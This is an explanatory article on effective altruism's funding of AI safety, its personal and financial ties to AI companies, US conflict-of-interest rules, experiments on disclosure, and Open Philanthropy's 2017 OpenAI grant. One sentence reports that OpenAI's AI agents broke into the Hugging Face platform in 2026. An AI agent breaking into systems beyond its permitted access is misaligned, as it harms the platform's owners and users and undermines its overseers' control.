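# Effective Altruism Ties and Conflicts of Interest in AI Organisations

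## Effective altruism and its links to AI organisations

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good for others. It grew out of work on global poverty between about 2009 and 2011, and many members now rank risks from artificial intelligence (AI) among the most pressing problems. EA donors paid for much of the early research on AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm. People who had worked for EA organisations, or lived on their grants, went on to direct AI companies, advise governments and test AI models. Some of them are related to one another, and some hold shares in the companies. These ties matter when someone makes a judgement that others depend on, such as whether a new model is safe to release.

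### From malaria nets to AI

In 2007 Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, who had worked at a hedge fund, founded GiveWell to vet charities with the methods they had used on investments. In 2009 Toby Ord, an ethicist at Oxford, founded Giving What We Can with his wife Bernadette Young, then training as a physician, and the philosopher William MacAskill. Its members pledge at least 10% of their income to effective charities. People in these circles typically recommended a charity that hands out insecticide-treated bed nets against malaria. In 2011 MacAskill and Benjamin Todd launched 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers rather than donations.

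The name "effective altruism" was chosen after the two Oxford groups had formed. MacAskill (2014), in *The history of the term 'effective altruism'*, recalled that the groups wanted to hire staff and needed an umbrella charity to do so. They also had no good word for the people involved, only the joke term "super-hardcore do-gooder". In December 2011, about seventeen people voted on a shortlist of names that included Rational Altruist Community and Effective Utilitarian Community, and Centre for Effective Altruism won clearly. MacAskill had expected the centre to be a legal shell that the public would never hear of, and thought the idea too abstract to catch on.

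AI was involved earlier than this history suggests. Readers of MacAskill's post found a wiki page from January 2003, titled "EffectiveAltruism", on a site for futurists. Its author argued that a donor with $1,000 could do more lasting good by supporting work on the singularity, the arrival of smarter-than-human intelligence, than by giving to an AIDS foundation. In the late 2000s, people with that outlook began to mix with the charity evaluators. They met on the discussion forum LessWrong and around two research groups, the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

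An argument from impartiality won over many of the members who had focused on poverty. If everyone's welfare counts equally, so does the welfare of people not yet born, who may vastly outnumber people alive today. Preventing human extinction would then be worth an enormous amount, even if the chance of making a difference is small. EA groups also compare causes by importance, tractability (how much of the problem extra resources could solve) and neglectedness (how little others already spend on it). In the early 2010s AI risk looked important and extremely neglected, but it was very unclear whether money could reduce it.

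Alexander Berger, chief executive of the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, writes in its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that he at first doubted AI work was as important or as tractable as his colleagues thought, but that rapid progress in AI changed his mind. Jacob Davis, a critic of effective altruism, disputes the case for AI safety work in Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026). He argues that nobody has a credible technical route to safe AI, and that the problem can hardly count as neglected when Anthropic, a leading AI company that presents itself as safety-focused, lists on the stock market at about $1.5 trillion. His argument about tractability is serious, but his argument about neglectedness is weaker because it treats money for building AI as if it were money for making AI safe, which is a far smaller sum.

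### The main organisations and their money

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the largest grantmaker with links to the movement. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna, through their foundation Good Ventures. The Centre for Effective Altruism runs the movement's conferences, supports its local groups and has taken over EA Funds, which makes smaller grants. 80,000 Hours gives free career advice and now directs readers mainly towards problems that AI could cause. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which began at Oxford, studies how governments and companies should manage AI and trains people for jobs in the field.

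Coefficient Giving funds much of the others' work. Good Ventures' *Grants Database* lists a $26 million grant to the Centre for Effective Altruism in March 2022, and Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* lists $441,613 to GovAI in February 2025. In *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026*, Moore (2026) describes Coefficient Giving as the largest single funder of "meta" charities, which work one step away from the people they hope to help.

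Coefficient Giving has directed more than $8 billion since 2014, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). According to Berger's letter, it directed over $1 billion of that in 2025, up more than 50% from the year before, including $157 million in grants for technical AI safety research, up from $46 million.

The share of the money that goes to AI is disputed. Davis wrote that nearly $490 million of roughly $840 million in 2025 grants went to "long-term and existential risk", overwhelmingly AI safety, and only about $150 million to global health and development. Those are 58% and 18% of the total. He took the figures from the *EA Grants Database*, a website that compiles what the big funders already publish. The $840 million therefore covers only published grants, and it is at least $160 million less than what Coefficient Giving reports.

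Moore, who works at Giving What We Can, which is part of the movement, gives a different split for the same year, with roughly 50% going to reducing global catastrophic risks, 35% to global health and 10% to animal welfare. Of $1 billion, that would be about $500 million for catastrophic risks and $350 million for global health. This supports Davis's figure for long-term risk but suggests that his figure for global health is far too low. The $200 million difference is close to the amount missing from the database's total.

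Double counting may explain the gap, though this is a guess. Coefficient Giving funds many grants that GiveWell recommends, so anyone who merges the two funders' lists has to count each of these grants under only one of them. Jacco (2025), in *Historical EA funding data*, removed the overlap from Open Philanthropy's side when compiling an earlier dataset. Published lists can also omit grants. A commenter on Jacco's post warned in 2025 that Open Philanthropy's database might at the time be missing up to half of that year's spending on catastrophic risks.

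"About half" is the safest statement of the share that goes to long-term and existential risk. Davis's headline, that the movement is increasingly just funding itself, is harder to defend when a third of its largest funder's money pays for things like bed nets and vaccination. It became harder still to defend a week after his article appeared, when Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, announced that Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures would put $4.5 billion into GiveWell's global health recommendations from 2026 through 2028, including $1 billion for 2026. According to the *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026), a digest for people who seek or give grants, Coefficient Giving is spending about $1 billion on AI safety this year as well.

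Coefficient Giving is by far the largest funder of AI safety. The *AI safety funder bulletin* puts its 2025 grants in the field at about $400 million. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, came next with $60 million, followed by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn finances, with $35 million. By these estimates, Coefficient Giving supplied more than 70% of everything the listed funders gave, so a researcher who falls out with it has few other funders to turn to. The figures are best guesses and count some money twice, as when one funder gives through another, but no plausible correction would change the ranking.

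The field could become somewhat less dependent on one couple's fortune and more dependent on an AI company's financial success. According to the same digest, Longview will move $350 million in 2026, and the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in the company behind ChatGPT, will give $250 million.

### How researchers describe the network

The best-known academic account is *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, by Ahmed and colleagues (2024). They studied how the AI safety community forms and sustains itself by examining four places where its members develop and share ideas: web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They concluded that several overlapping groups had merged into one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. Effective altruism, concern about existential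 risk and longtermism (the view that improving the far future is a moral priority) supplied the common ideas. Members then spread into technology companies, universities and policy organisations.

Funding sped this up. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, through which the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried made grants, paid for many of the community's organisations and projects before his exchange went bankrupt. The bankruptcy ended the fund, but Ahmed and colleagues found the community "still going strong".

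The researchers' method, a close reading of forums and papers, can explain how a student who joins a reading group ends up on a safety team at an AI company, but not how often a shared funder changes anyone's decision, which they did not try to measure. They also largely left out the neighbouring field of AI ethics, whose members concentrate on present harms such as discrimination, so their study has no comparison group. Ahmed also saw an advantage in the overlaps, arguing at a Stanford workshop that they had made for "enviably effective field-building", in the words of a summary by the McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society.

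In 2026, researchers mapped co-authorship across AI safety and AI ethics and found that about 83% of the links joined authors in the same field. Both fields are insular by this measure. Co-authorship is only a rough proxy for the ties at issue here, since people can share a funder, an employer or a house without writing a paper together.

Career programmes are a more direct link. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave its first $250,000 to the student side project that became MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. MATS now takes around 100 scholars at a time and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. Several of the largest AI companies and some government institutes draw a good part of their safety teams from these alumni, according to Berger's letter. Berger describes this as a success, which it is from a funder's point of view, but it also means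 that a company's safety team, the official who checks the company and the outside researcher who criticises both may all have started their careers with funding from the same grantmaker.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI called in two outside groups to investigate. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reported that one of them, the nonprofit Redwood Research, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. The grant is not evidence that Redwood's investigators treated OpenAI more leniently or more harshly than they otherwise would have.

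### Six kinds of tie

Phrases like "EA-linked" can refer to any of six kinds of tie between a person and the movement, its donors or an AI company. Some of these ties are much easier to check than others.

| Tie | Where to check it | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Stated membership | The person's own words | Nobody keeps a full list of members |
| Past employment | CVs, staff pages, annual reports | Short contracts and volunteering leave little trace |
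| Grant funding | Funders' databases | Funders do not publish every grant |
| Board or trustee seat | Charity and company registers | Informal advisers rarely appear |
| Family or household | The person's own statement, reliable reporting | Few public records, and good reasons for privacy |
| Shareholding | Stock market filings, officials' ethics forms | Private companies seldom name all their owners |

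Grants are the easiest ties to trace. EA Funds' *Grants Database* alone lists 1,591 grants between 2017 and 2025, with amounts and recipients. Family ties usually become public only when someone volunteers the information. Berger mentioned in a footnote to his letter that his wife had joined MATS as a research manager in December 2025. Shareholdings in private companies are nearly as hard to trace. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. According to Pollard, a spokesperson told The New York Times that Moskovitz and Tuna had moved the stake into a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally, but did not name the nonprofit.

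Stated membership is the hardest tie to interpret, although it seems the simplest. In September 2023 OpenAI told a journalist that "none of our board members are effective altruists". Two months later the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and Semafor's *The AI industry turns against its favorite philosophy* (2023) counted three of its six members as having deep ties to the movement. The evidence was solid for two of them. Helen Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy, Tasha McCauley sat on the board of the EA charity Effective Ventures, and both were on GovAI's board.

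The evidence against the third, Adam D'Angelo, was weaker. He had worked with Moskovitz at Facebook, sat on the board of Moskovitz's software company Asana, and had voiced similar worries about AI. The Asana seat is a real tie to a major donor, but his worries about AI don't show a link to effective altruism, because many people outside the movement share them.

OpenAI's denial and Semafor's count can both be true, since OpenAI was talking about identity and Semafor about connections. The movement's own definition allows for this. Giving What We Can's *What is effective altruism?* distinguishes the intellectual project of working out how to do the most good from the community of people who try to do it. Someone can accept the ideas but avoid the community, or be paid by an EA charity while privately thinking the ideas are wrong. The label has also been a liability since Bankman-Fried's conviction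 for fraud, which gives people a motive to drop it and their opponents a motive to apply it to them. Organisations are hard to label too, and a commenter on Jacco's post pointed out that being "an EA funder" is not a yes-or-no matter. Jobs, grants and board seats, however, can be checked whatever the person believes.

### When a tie becomes a conflict of interest

The political theorist Dennis Thompson set out the standard account of conflicts of interest in *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest* (1993), an article for doctors and medical researchers. Professionals have a primary interest, which is whatever their role exists to serve, such as a patient's health or the soundness of a study. They also have secondary interests, such as income, prestige or the welfare of family and friends, most of which are legitimate. A conflict exists when circumstances make it likely that a secondary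 interest will have too much influence on a judgement about the primary one, so a tie alone is not a conflict.

On Thompson's account, a conflict of interest is a feature of someone's situation and does not imply wrongdoing. A doctor who owns shares in a drug company has a conflict but may still prescribe impeccably. Thompson focused on circumstances because outsiders can see what people own but can rarely see why they made a decision. He judged the seriousness of a conflict by how likely the interest is to sway the decision and how much harm could result.

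Suppose a parent sits on the committee that chooses a school's lunch supplier, and part-owns a catering firm that has bid for the contract. The primary interest is good, affordable food for the children, and the secondary interest is the parent's profit. The parent can tell the other members about the stake (disclosure), leave the room for the discussion and vote (recusal), or sell the stake (divestment). If the firm belongs to the parent's brother instead, the parent has a non-financial interest, because loyalty could sway their vote without any payment. Scholars disagree about whether formal rules should cover such interests.

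Berger's footnote describes a conflict of this kind. He leads an organisation that should choose grantees on merit, and one of them, MATS, employs his wife, which gives his household a financial interest in how MATS fares. He disclosed this voluntarily in a public letter, but did not say there whether he stays out of decisions about MATS's grants. Divestment would mean asking his wife to resign, which few people would think reasonable. Most ties to effective altruism present the same difficulty, because a former job, a friendship or a conviction about the future of humanity cannot be sold like shares. The practical choices are to disclose the tie and, where the stakes are high enough, to let someone else decide.

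## Conflict-of-interest rules and the effects of disclosure

No single law covers conflicts of interest in AI organisations. The rules depend on the post: company directors are subject to securities and company law, charities to the tax authority's rules, officials to ethics law, and researchers to the policies of the journals that publish them. Thompson's point that ownership is easier to see than motive largely explains why almost all of these rules cover money and close family, few cover friends or past employers, and hardly any cover beliefs.

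### What each rule requires

Five sets of rules matter most for people in this field. Federal ethics law has two rows because it consists of a criminal statute and a broader regulation.

| Rule | What it requires | Who counts as close |
|---|---|---|
| Item 404 of Regulation S-K (listed companies) | The company tells investors about deals above $120,000 in which an insider or a relative has a material interest | Spouse, children, parents, siblings, step-parents, stepchildren, in-laws, and anyone sharing the home except tenants and employees |
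| Section 144 of Delaware's company law (directors and officers) | To protect a deal from legal challenge, the director tells the board about the interest and disinterested directors vote | No list: any relationship that would reasonably impair a director's objectivity |
| Form 990 (charities) | The charity reports business with insiders and their relatives, including pay above $10,000 to a relative | Spouse, siblings, ancestors, descendants down to great-grandchildren, and the spouses of siblings and descendants |
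| 18 U.S.C. 208 (federal officials) | The official stays out of matters that affect their own finances or those of someone close | Spouse, minor children, business partners, and any organisation the official serves or is negotiating to join |
| 5 CFR 2635.502 (federal officials) | The official stays out of matters involving specific parties if a reasonable person would question their impartiality | Household, close relatives, the employers of a spouse, parent or child, the official's own employers in the past year, and organisations the official helps to run |
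| Medical journals' disclosure form (authors) | The author lists relevant interests, mostly financial ones from the past three years | The form names no relatives |

Item 404, set out in the eCFR's *Transactions with related persons, promoters and certain control persons*, requires a company to name any insider with an interest in a deal, explain the connection, and give the approximate dollar value of the deal and of the insider's interest in it. Insiders are directors, executive officers and anyone with more than 5% of the voting shares. A company that is going public must cover two extra years. Someone whose only link to the other party is a seat on its board, or a stake below 10%, does not count as having an interest in the deal, an exception that matters in a field where the same people sit on several boards.

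The rule may soon change. The Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC) November proposal, *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026), would amend Item 404, among other rules. One SEC commissioner has also suggested raising the $120,000 threshold, according to Mondaq's *SEC Soliciting Comments on Potential Deregulation of Public Company Disclosures*. Existing requirements stay in effect in the meantime, as the law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026).

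Most large US companies are incorporated in Delaware. Under section 144 of the state's corporate law, a director with an interest in a deal can protect the deal by telling the board the material facts and having a majority of the disinterested directors approve it in good faith and without gross negligence. If most of the board has an interest, a committee of at least two disinterested directors must approve the deal instead, according to the law firm Richards, Layton & Finger (2025).

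The Delaware State Senate's *Senate Substitute No. 1 for Senate Bill No. 21* (2025) gave Section 144 of Delaware's General Corporation Law its present form. Directors are now disinterested if they are not parties to the deal and have neither a material interest in it nor a material relationship with anyone who does, a definition that Mondaq's *Delaware Amends DGCL Section 144 to Add Safe Harbors* quotes in full. Skadden's *New Day, New Rules* (2026) explains that courts also now presume that directors of listed companies are disinterested if they meet the stock exchange's criteria for independence, unless a challenger produces "substantial and particularized facts". Showing that an interested person put them on the board is not enough. Anyone who suspects that loyalty to a cause swayed such a director would need evidence about that director and that deal.

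Most US charities file Form 990 with the Internal Revenue Service every year, and anyone can read it. Charities report on it whether any directors, officers or key employees have family or business ties to one another, and whether the charity has a written conflict-of-interest policy, which tax law does not require. Public charities can black out their donors' names, but private foundations have to list the grants they make, so foundations' returns are often a better source on who funds a charity than the charity's own.

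Federal officials face the strictest rules. Section 208 makes it a crime for them to take part in a government matter in which they, or the people and organisations in the table, have a financial interest. The Office of Government Ethics' regulation, *Personal and business relationships* (2025), covers less direct ties. An official who sees that a reasonable person would question their impartiality must stay out of the matter, unless the agency decides that its need for the official outweighs the concern. The official's reputation for honesty is irrelevant to that decision.

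Journals have no such powers, though an editor can refuse a paper. Many use a disclosure form from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors. *Non-financial conflicts of interest in medicine* (Van Beersel Krejcikova, Korfitsen and colleagues, 2026) counts twelve items on the form about financial interests and one about "other financial or non-financial interests", with no guidance on which non-financial interests belong there. This count slightly understates the form's coverage of non-financial interests, because one of the twelve items covers leadership roles in societies and advocacy groups, paid or unpaid.

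### One adviser under every rule

Suppose Ruth, an adviser, is married to an engineer who earns $300,000 a year at an AI company and owns some of its shares. Ruth left a think tank six months ago, where a foundation's grant had paid her salary. She believes advanced AI could kill a great many people.

Her husband's job is the easiest fact for disclosure rules to catch. If Ruth joins the board of the company that employs him, Item 404 requires the company to report his pay. Posner's *New interps under Item 404, related-person transactions* explains that SEC staff count all of his compensation towards the reporting threshold. The SEC enforces the rule, and Mondaq's *SEC Enforcement Reminds Companies to Disclose Related Person Transactions with Family Members* describes a company that paid a penalty over undisclosed pay to the siblings and children of its executives and directors. If Ruth joins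 another company's board, Item 404 requires disclosure only if the two companies do business and her husband has a material interest in the deal. In that case, Delaware law also gives her good reason to tell her fellow directors and leave the vote to them, but it does not require anyone to tell the public.

Charities have to disclose much less on Form 990. If Ruth joins the board of a charity that tests AI models, including those made by her husband's employer, the charity's return would normally show nothing about the marriage unless the charity paid him or did business with a company he controlled.

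In government, Ruth could not work on anything that would directly and predictably affect her husband's shares or his job. That includes rules aimed at AI companies as a group. If he sold the shares, section 208 would restrict her much less. The regulation would still keep her away from most contracts or tests involving his employer, but not from general policy. In one of its examples, a Labor Department employee may help draft a safety law that will cost a spouse's employer money, because the law affects all employers with five or more staff.

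On the journal form, Ruth would have to decide for herself whether her husband's job belongs under "other".

Ruth's tie to the foundation is harder to bring under these rules. Item 404 and Form 990 do not require disclosure of who funded a director's last job. Delaware law might treat the tie as a material relationship if the foundation were a party to a deal, depending on how much Ruth still owed to it or hoped for from it. The federal regulation covers former employers for one year, but her employer was the think tank. She would have to stay out of the think tank's business with the government but not necessarily the foundation's, unless she had a contract with the foundation or was seeking one. The journal form has the least legal force of these rules but covers the foundation most clearly, because it requires disclosure of grants over three years, including money that went to the author's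 institution.

None of the rules clearly covers Ruth's belief. The federal regulation includes a note that nothing in it should suggest that employees step aside because of their "political, religious, or moral views". The regulation does cover active participation in an organisation. For example, an official who chairs the annual fundraising drive of a group restoring a railway station should not help decide the group's tax status. Paying dues or making donations does not count as active participation, so Ruth could give 10% of her income to charities that a movement recommends without creating a covered relationship. Running one of the movement's organisations would create one, but only with that organisation.

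The rules barely address friendship. Their lists of relatives leave out friends, former partners and cousins, although Item 404 and the federal regulation both count people who share a home. Only the regulation discusses friendship directly. In its example, an official is testing a jet engine, and the official's lifelong best friend is in charge of promoting it. The two have no covered relationship, but the official could reasonably conclude that they should stop working on the test. Because AI safety is a small field, this example may be relevant there more often than the list of in-laws.

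### Whether a belief can be a conflict

Medical researchers have argued for years about whether conflict-of-interest rules should extend further to beliefs and loyalties. Bero and Grundy (2016), in *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest*, want to define the term narrowly and offer three rules of thumb. First, people can, at least in theory, eliminate a conflict of interest, for instance by selling shares, but they cannot eliminate their training. Second, a conflict pushes judgement in a consistent direction. Third, its influence can spread far beyond one person, as when a company sponsors research across a whole field. In their view, beliefs fail these tests, while personal relationships can pass the first two, since people predictably help their friends and harm their enemies.

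Bero and Grundy also worry about who gets excluded. They cite an analysis of advisory committees at the US Food and Drug Administration, in which every recusal over an "intellectual" conflict led to a decision that favoured industry. No expert had to recuse themselves for supporting a drug. Bero and Grundy would rather choose panel members with opposing views, publish a summary of each member's background and outlook, and reserve recusal for financial conflicts.

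*The dangers of neglecting non-financial conflicts of interest in health and medicine* (Wiersma, Kerridge and Lipworth, 2017) argues that financial and non-financial conflicts do not differ meaningfully in kind. A wish for status can compete with a duty just as money can, and the two are often entangled, as when a drug company both pays a doctor and promotes the doctor as a leading expert. The paper's starkest example is the Tuskegee study, in which US researchers left African-American men with syphilis untreated to see what the disease would do. The study shows that people do terrible things for reasons other than money. It is weaker evidence that declarations of interest would help, and Wiersma and colleagues say that independent review and a voice for the community could have prevented the harm.

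*A literature review of non-financial conflicts of interest in healthcare research* (Bauer, Orchard and colleagues, 2025) found that 198 of 206 publications treated non-financial interests as conflicts, and that 150 of those 198 favoured managing them. These figures count opinions, though, and nearly half of the publications were editorials, letters or similar pieces. Only six discussed actual instances, and people who think the concept is confused have little reason to write about it.

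There is little evidence on the size of the effect. Van Beersel Krejcikova and colleagues found only a small number of observational studies, which had rarely been replicated. They cite one analysis of 200 clinical trials in which 57% disclosed financial interests and 4% disclosed non-financial ones. Nobody knows how much of that gap is due to non-financial interests being rarer and how much is due to researchers not disclosing them.

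Membership of a movement is a hard case for both sides because it combines beliefs, friends, jobs and grants. Anyone who knew what Ruth thought about AI could guess that she would be slower than most to approve a new model, so Bero and Grundy seem wrong, in her case, to say that the bias from a belief has no predictable direction. Their argument works better when all we know about someone is that they belong to the movement. Some effective altruists work at AI companies and others want those companies to stop, so membership alone is a poor guide to how someone would judge Anthropic.

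The elimination test also gives an odd result. Ruth could leave the movement and still be exactly as worried about AI. Few people would deny that a brother's wealth can create a conflict of interest, even though she could never stop being his sister.

A movement most resembles an industry sponsor in how widely it can influence a field. One believer affects few decisions, but a grantmaker that supplies most of a field's money can spread one outlook across it, even if it has no product to sell. This is a reason to declare grants, which people can check, and doing so does not require anyone to disclose their beliefs.

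The approach of Wiersma and colleagues would cover more of the interests that matter in a close-knit movement, including friendships, standing in the group and hopes of a next job. *Beyond Money*, a paper on doctors who refuse treatments on grounds of conscience, adds that acting on a moral view can win recognition from people who share it. But it is hard to decide which views people should have to declare. An adviser who thinks that fears about AI are overblown may hold that view just as firmly, and may also have friends and job prospects that depend on it. If Ruth has to declare her outlook, he should have to declare his. Readers would also learn very little from a one-line declaration, as Wiersma and colleagues concede when they ask what it means for someone to declare that they are a feminist.

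The law professor Marc Rodwin, debating Wiersma, Kerridge and colleagues in a medical journal, argued that many non-financial interests are part of life and that nobody can avoid them. Some of the publications that Bauer and colleagues reviewed also note that the people with the fewest such interests tend to know the least about the subject. In AI safety, where one funder has paid for much of the training and research, a rule against all ties would exclude a large share of the experts.

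NICE, the British body that writes national treatment guidelines, has found a workable compromise. Its code, quoted in *Managing Conflicts of Interest*, counts a public statement as an interest if it expresses a clear opinion on the matter under consideration and could reasonably seem prejudicial. It also counts holding office in an advocacy group with a direct interest in that matter. Under this rule, someone joining a panel on whether a particular AI model is safe would have to declare an article in which they had already called it unsafe, but not their general outlook. The panel's chair can check both public statements and offices held, and the rule treats people who worry about AI the same way as people who dismiss the worry.

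### How disclosure changes advice

Most of these rules assume that people can protect themselves once they know about a conflict of interest. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) showed that disclosure can leave them worse off.

The fullest account of the experiment is in Cain's dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. The researchers recruited 147 students at Carnegie Mellon University. Some estimated the value of the coins in six jars, which held between $10 and $27, after seeing each jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away. The others were advisers, who could examine the jars closely before writing down a suggested value. Estimators and one group of advisers earned more when the estimates were accurate. The other two groups earned more when the estimates were too high, and for one of these, a note in large bold type told the estimator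 how the adviser was paid.

| Average across the six jars (true value $18.16) | Adviser paid for accuracy | Adviser paid for high estimates, undisclosed | Adviser paid for high estimates, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of the estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

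Disclosure raised the advisers' suggestions by $4. The gap between suggestion and estimate widened by only about $2.50, so the estimators did not discount the advice enough to offset the extra bias. The increase in their errors was statistically significant, and the fall in their earnings narrowly missed the usual threshold (p = 0.052).

Cain identified a flaw in the first experiment. People tended to undervalue the jars, so an inflated suggestion was sometimes closer to the truth than an honest one, and an estimator who sensibly marked it down ended up further away. He and his colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with 261 people and four houses in Pittsburgh, which had sold for between $175,000 and about $200,000. Each adviser stayed with the same estimator for four rounds and wrote out the disclosure by hand. Suggestions averaged about $204,500 when both wanted accuracy, $236,137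 when the adviser had a hidden conflict and $255,394 when the adviser disclosed it. The extra bias in the first experiment was therefore not just a result of using coin jars.

The extra bias has two likely causes, which Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) went on to study in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*. Advisers may exaggerate because they expect the listener to discount what they say. They may also feel less guilty about misleading someone who has had fair warning, an effect psychologists call moral licensing.

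Listeners find it hard to ignore a number once they have seen it. In another study in Cain's dissertation, 112 students estimated quantities such as the US population after seeing a suggested answer that was 50% too high or too low. Some were warned that the suggestion came from someone who wanted them to answer too high, or too low. The suggestions pulled the students' answers up or down, and the warnings made no significant difference.

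Advisers in these experiments could not avoid the conflict, but in *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) let some advisers do so. Advisers knew how many dots in a grid of 900 were filled, and advised someone who could see only nine of the dots. When advisers had no choice about their pay and earned most if the other person guessed at least 100 too high, disclosure again made their advice more biased. It overshot the truth by an average of 92 dots with disclosure and 29 without it.

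In the next experiment, with 101 pairs, advisers could turn down that pay and earn a smaller sum for an accurate guess. Without disclosure, 63% accepted the conflict, compared with 33% when they knew they would have to disclose it. The average overshoot fell from 62 dots to 8, and the share of people who guessed within ten dots of the truth rose from 14% to 35%.

A third experiment, with 248 advisers, compared compulsory with voluntary disclosure. The share of advisers who accepted the conflict was 39% without disclosure, 23% when it was voluntary and 16% when it was compulsory, and the last two figures did not differ significantly. In the voluntary group, however, people learned when their adviser had chosen not to disclose, which is much easier to miss outside a laboratory.

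For AI organisations, these results suggest that disclosure works best for interests that people can still refuse, such as shares, consulting fees and new board seats. It is less promising for a marriage, a past employer or a lifelong conviction, which the adviser can no longer refuse. In those cases, the earlier experiments suggest that disclosure may make advice more biased. That risk may depend on the setting. In *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, Sah (2019) found that disclosure could reduce bias where advisers thought the norm was to put clients first, and increase it where they thought the norm was to look after themselves.

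Disclosure can also make advice harder to refuse. In six experiments reported in *The Burden of Disclosure*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that people trusted an adviser less after a disclosure but could feel more pressure to comply, because they now knew what the adviser stood to gain. In *Insinuation Anxiety* (2018), the same researchers reported a related effect, which also applied to non-financial conflicts: people worried that rejecting the advice would look like an accusation. A minister whose adviser mentions a husband at an AI company might well have the same worry. *Conflict of Interest Disclosure With High-Quality Advice* (Sah and Feiler, 2020), which covered six experiments with 1,766 people, found that disclosure put even advisers who gave good advice at a disadvantage.

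In a later review, *The paradox of disclosure* (2023), Sah recommends involving an outside third party. Delaware's vote of disinterested directors and the federal recusal rules are similar in that they give the decision to someone without the interest, so nobody has to guess how far to discount a colleague's judgement. Item 404, Form 990 and the journal form mostly leave readers to guess this for themselves.

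It is uncertain how far these findings hold outside the laboratory. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that experiments with encouraging results often make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying. The experiments with discouraging results also have limits, since they mostly involved anonymous strangers playing for a few dollars, with no journalists or regulators reading the disclosures.

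Field evidence comes mainly from US laws that make drug companies' payments to doctors public, and *Keeping a Clean Reputation* summarises several studies of these laws. After Massachusetts passed such a law, doctors prescribed fewer antidepressants, antipsychotics and statins. The drop included both generic and branded drugs, so it is hard to attribute to weaker marketing alone. The federal law barely changed the average payment but concentrated the money on fewer doctors. In states that required public posting, payments fell for doctors who had accepted less than $100 and rose for those who had accepted more.

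## Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI

Until August 2017, Open Philanthropy published its staff's personal ties to the organisations it funded. The best-known of these disclosures came with a March 2017 grant to OpenAI, then a nonprofit research laboratory just over a year old. According to Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017), the grant was $30 million, or $10 million a year for three years, for general support rather than a particular project. Open Philanthropy received no shares. Its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee the laboratory's work on safety and governance.

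### Why Open Philanthropy wanted a board seat

OpenAI had asked about funding for safety research. Open Philanthropy responded by proposing a partnership, and wrote that the case for the grant "hinges on the benefits we anticipate from our partnership". It thought the money would probably do some good by itself, but mainly wanted to influence how OpenAI handled safety.

Open Philanthropy reasoned that if AI transformed the world within 20 years, OpenAI would probably influence events far more than groups that only worked on the risks. Leading laboratories could give safety researchers good jobs, make their work respectable and shape policy debates. Open Philanthropy therefore wanted a close relationship with an industry organisation that was trying to build transformative AI, was advancing the state of the art and employed top researchers. It judged that OpenAI and DeepMind best fitted this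 description.

Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week. He expected to argue for alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend), for close analysis of future policy problems and for high-quality basic research.

Open Philanthropy expected the size of the grant to surprise readers, and explained that it was willing to spend heavily for a small chance of a very large effect. It usually avoided supplying too much of any grantee's budget, partly because a dependent grantee answers mainly to its funder, but OpenAI had plenty of other funding.

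The two organisations had disagreed about openness. At its launch, OpenAI stressed distributing AI as broadly as possible, while Open Philanthropy thought some breakthroughs might need to stay secret to prevent accidents or misuse. By 2017 OpenAI had moved towards that view, and Open Philanthropy called its leaders "highly value-aligned with us", though it expected new disagreements might come up.

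OpenAI became one of the most important organisations in AI, so Open Philanthropy made a good choice of laboratory. That does not show whether a board seat was a good way to make OpenAI safer.

### The people in the disclosure

Near the end of the grant page, Open Philanthropy disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Holden Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

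The advisory roles may matter more than the engagement. Open Philanthropy had picked out OpenAI and DeepMind "based in large part on the views of our technical advisors", and it consulted its advisers again while considering the grant. It did not name the advisers it relied on, so Amodei and Christiano may not have been among them. If they were, OpenAI employees helped to judge whether OpenAI deserved the money. Open Philanthropy also spoke to other AI laboratories and to safety organisations, which would have given it some independent opinions.

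Some criticism of the grant blurs what came before it and what came after.

| Person | In March 2017 | Later role at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Holden Karnofsky | Head of Open Philanthropy, about to join OpenAI's board | Director until autumn 2021 |
| Dario Amodei | OpenAI researcher and adviser to Open Philanthropy | Vice president from 2019; left at the end of 2020 |
| Daniela Amodei | No job at OpenAI | Joined in 2018 and became a vice president; left at the end of 2020 |
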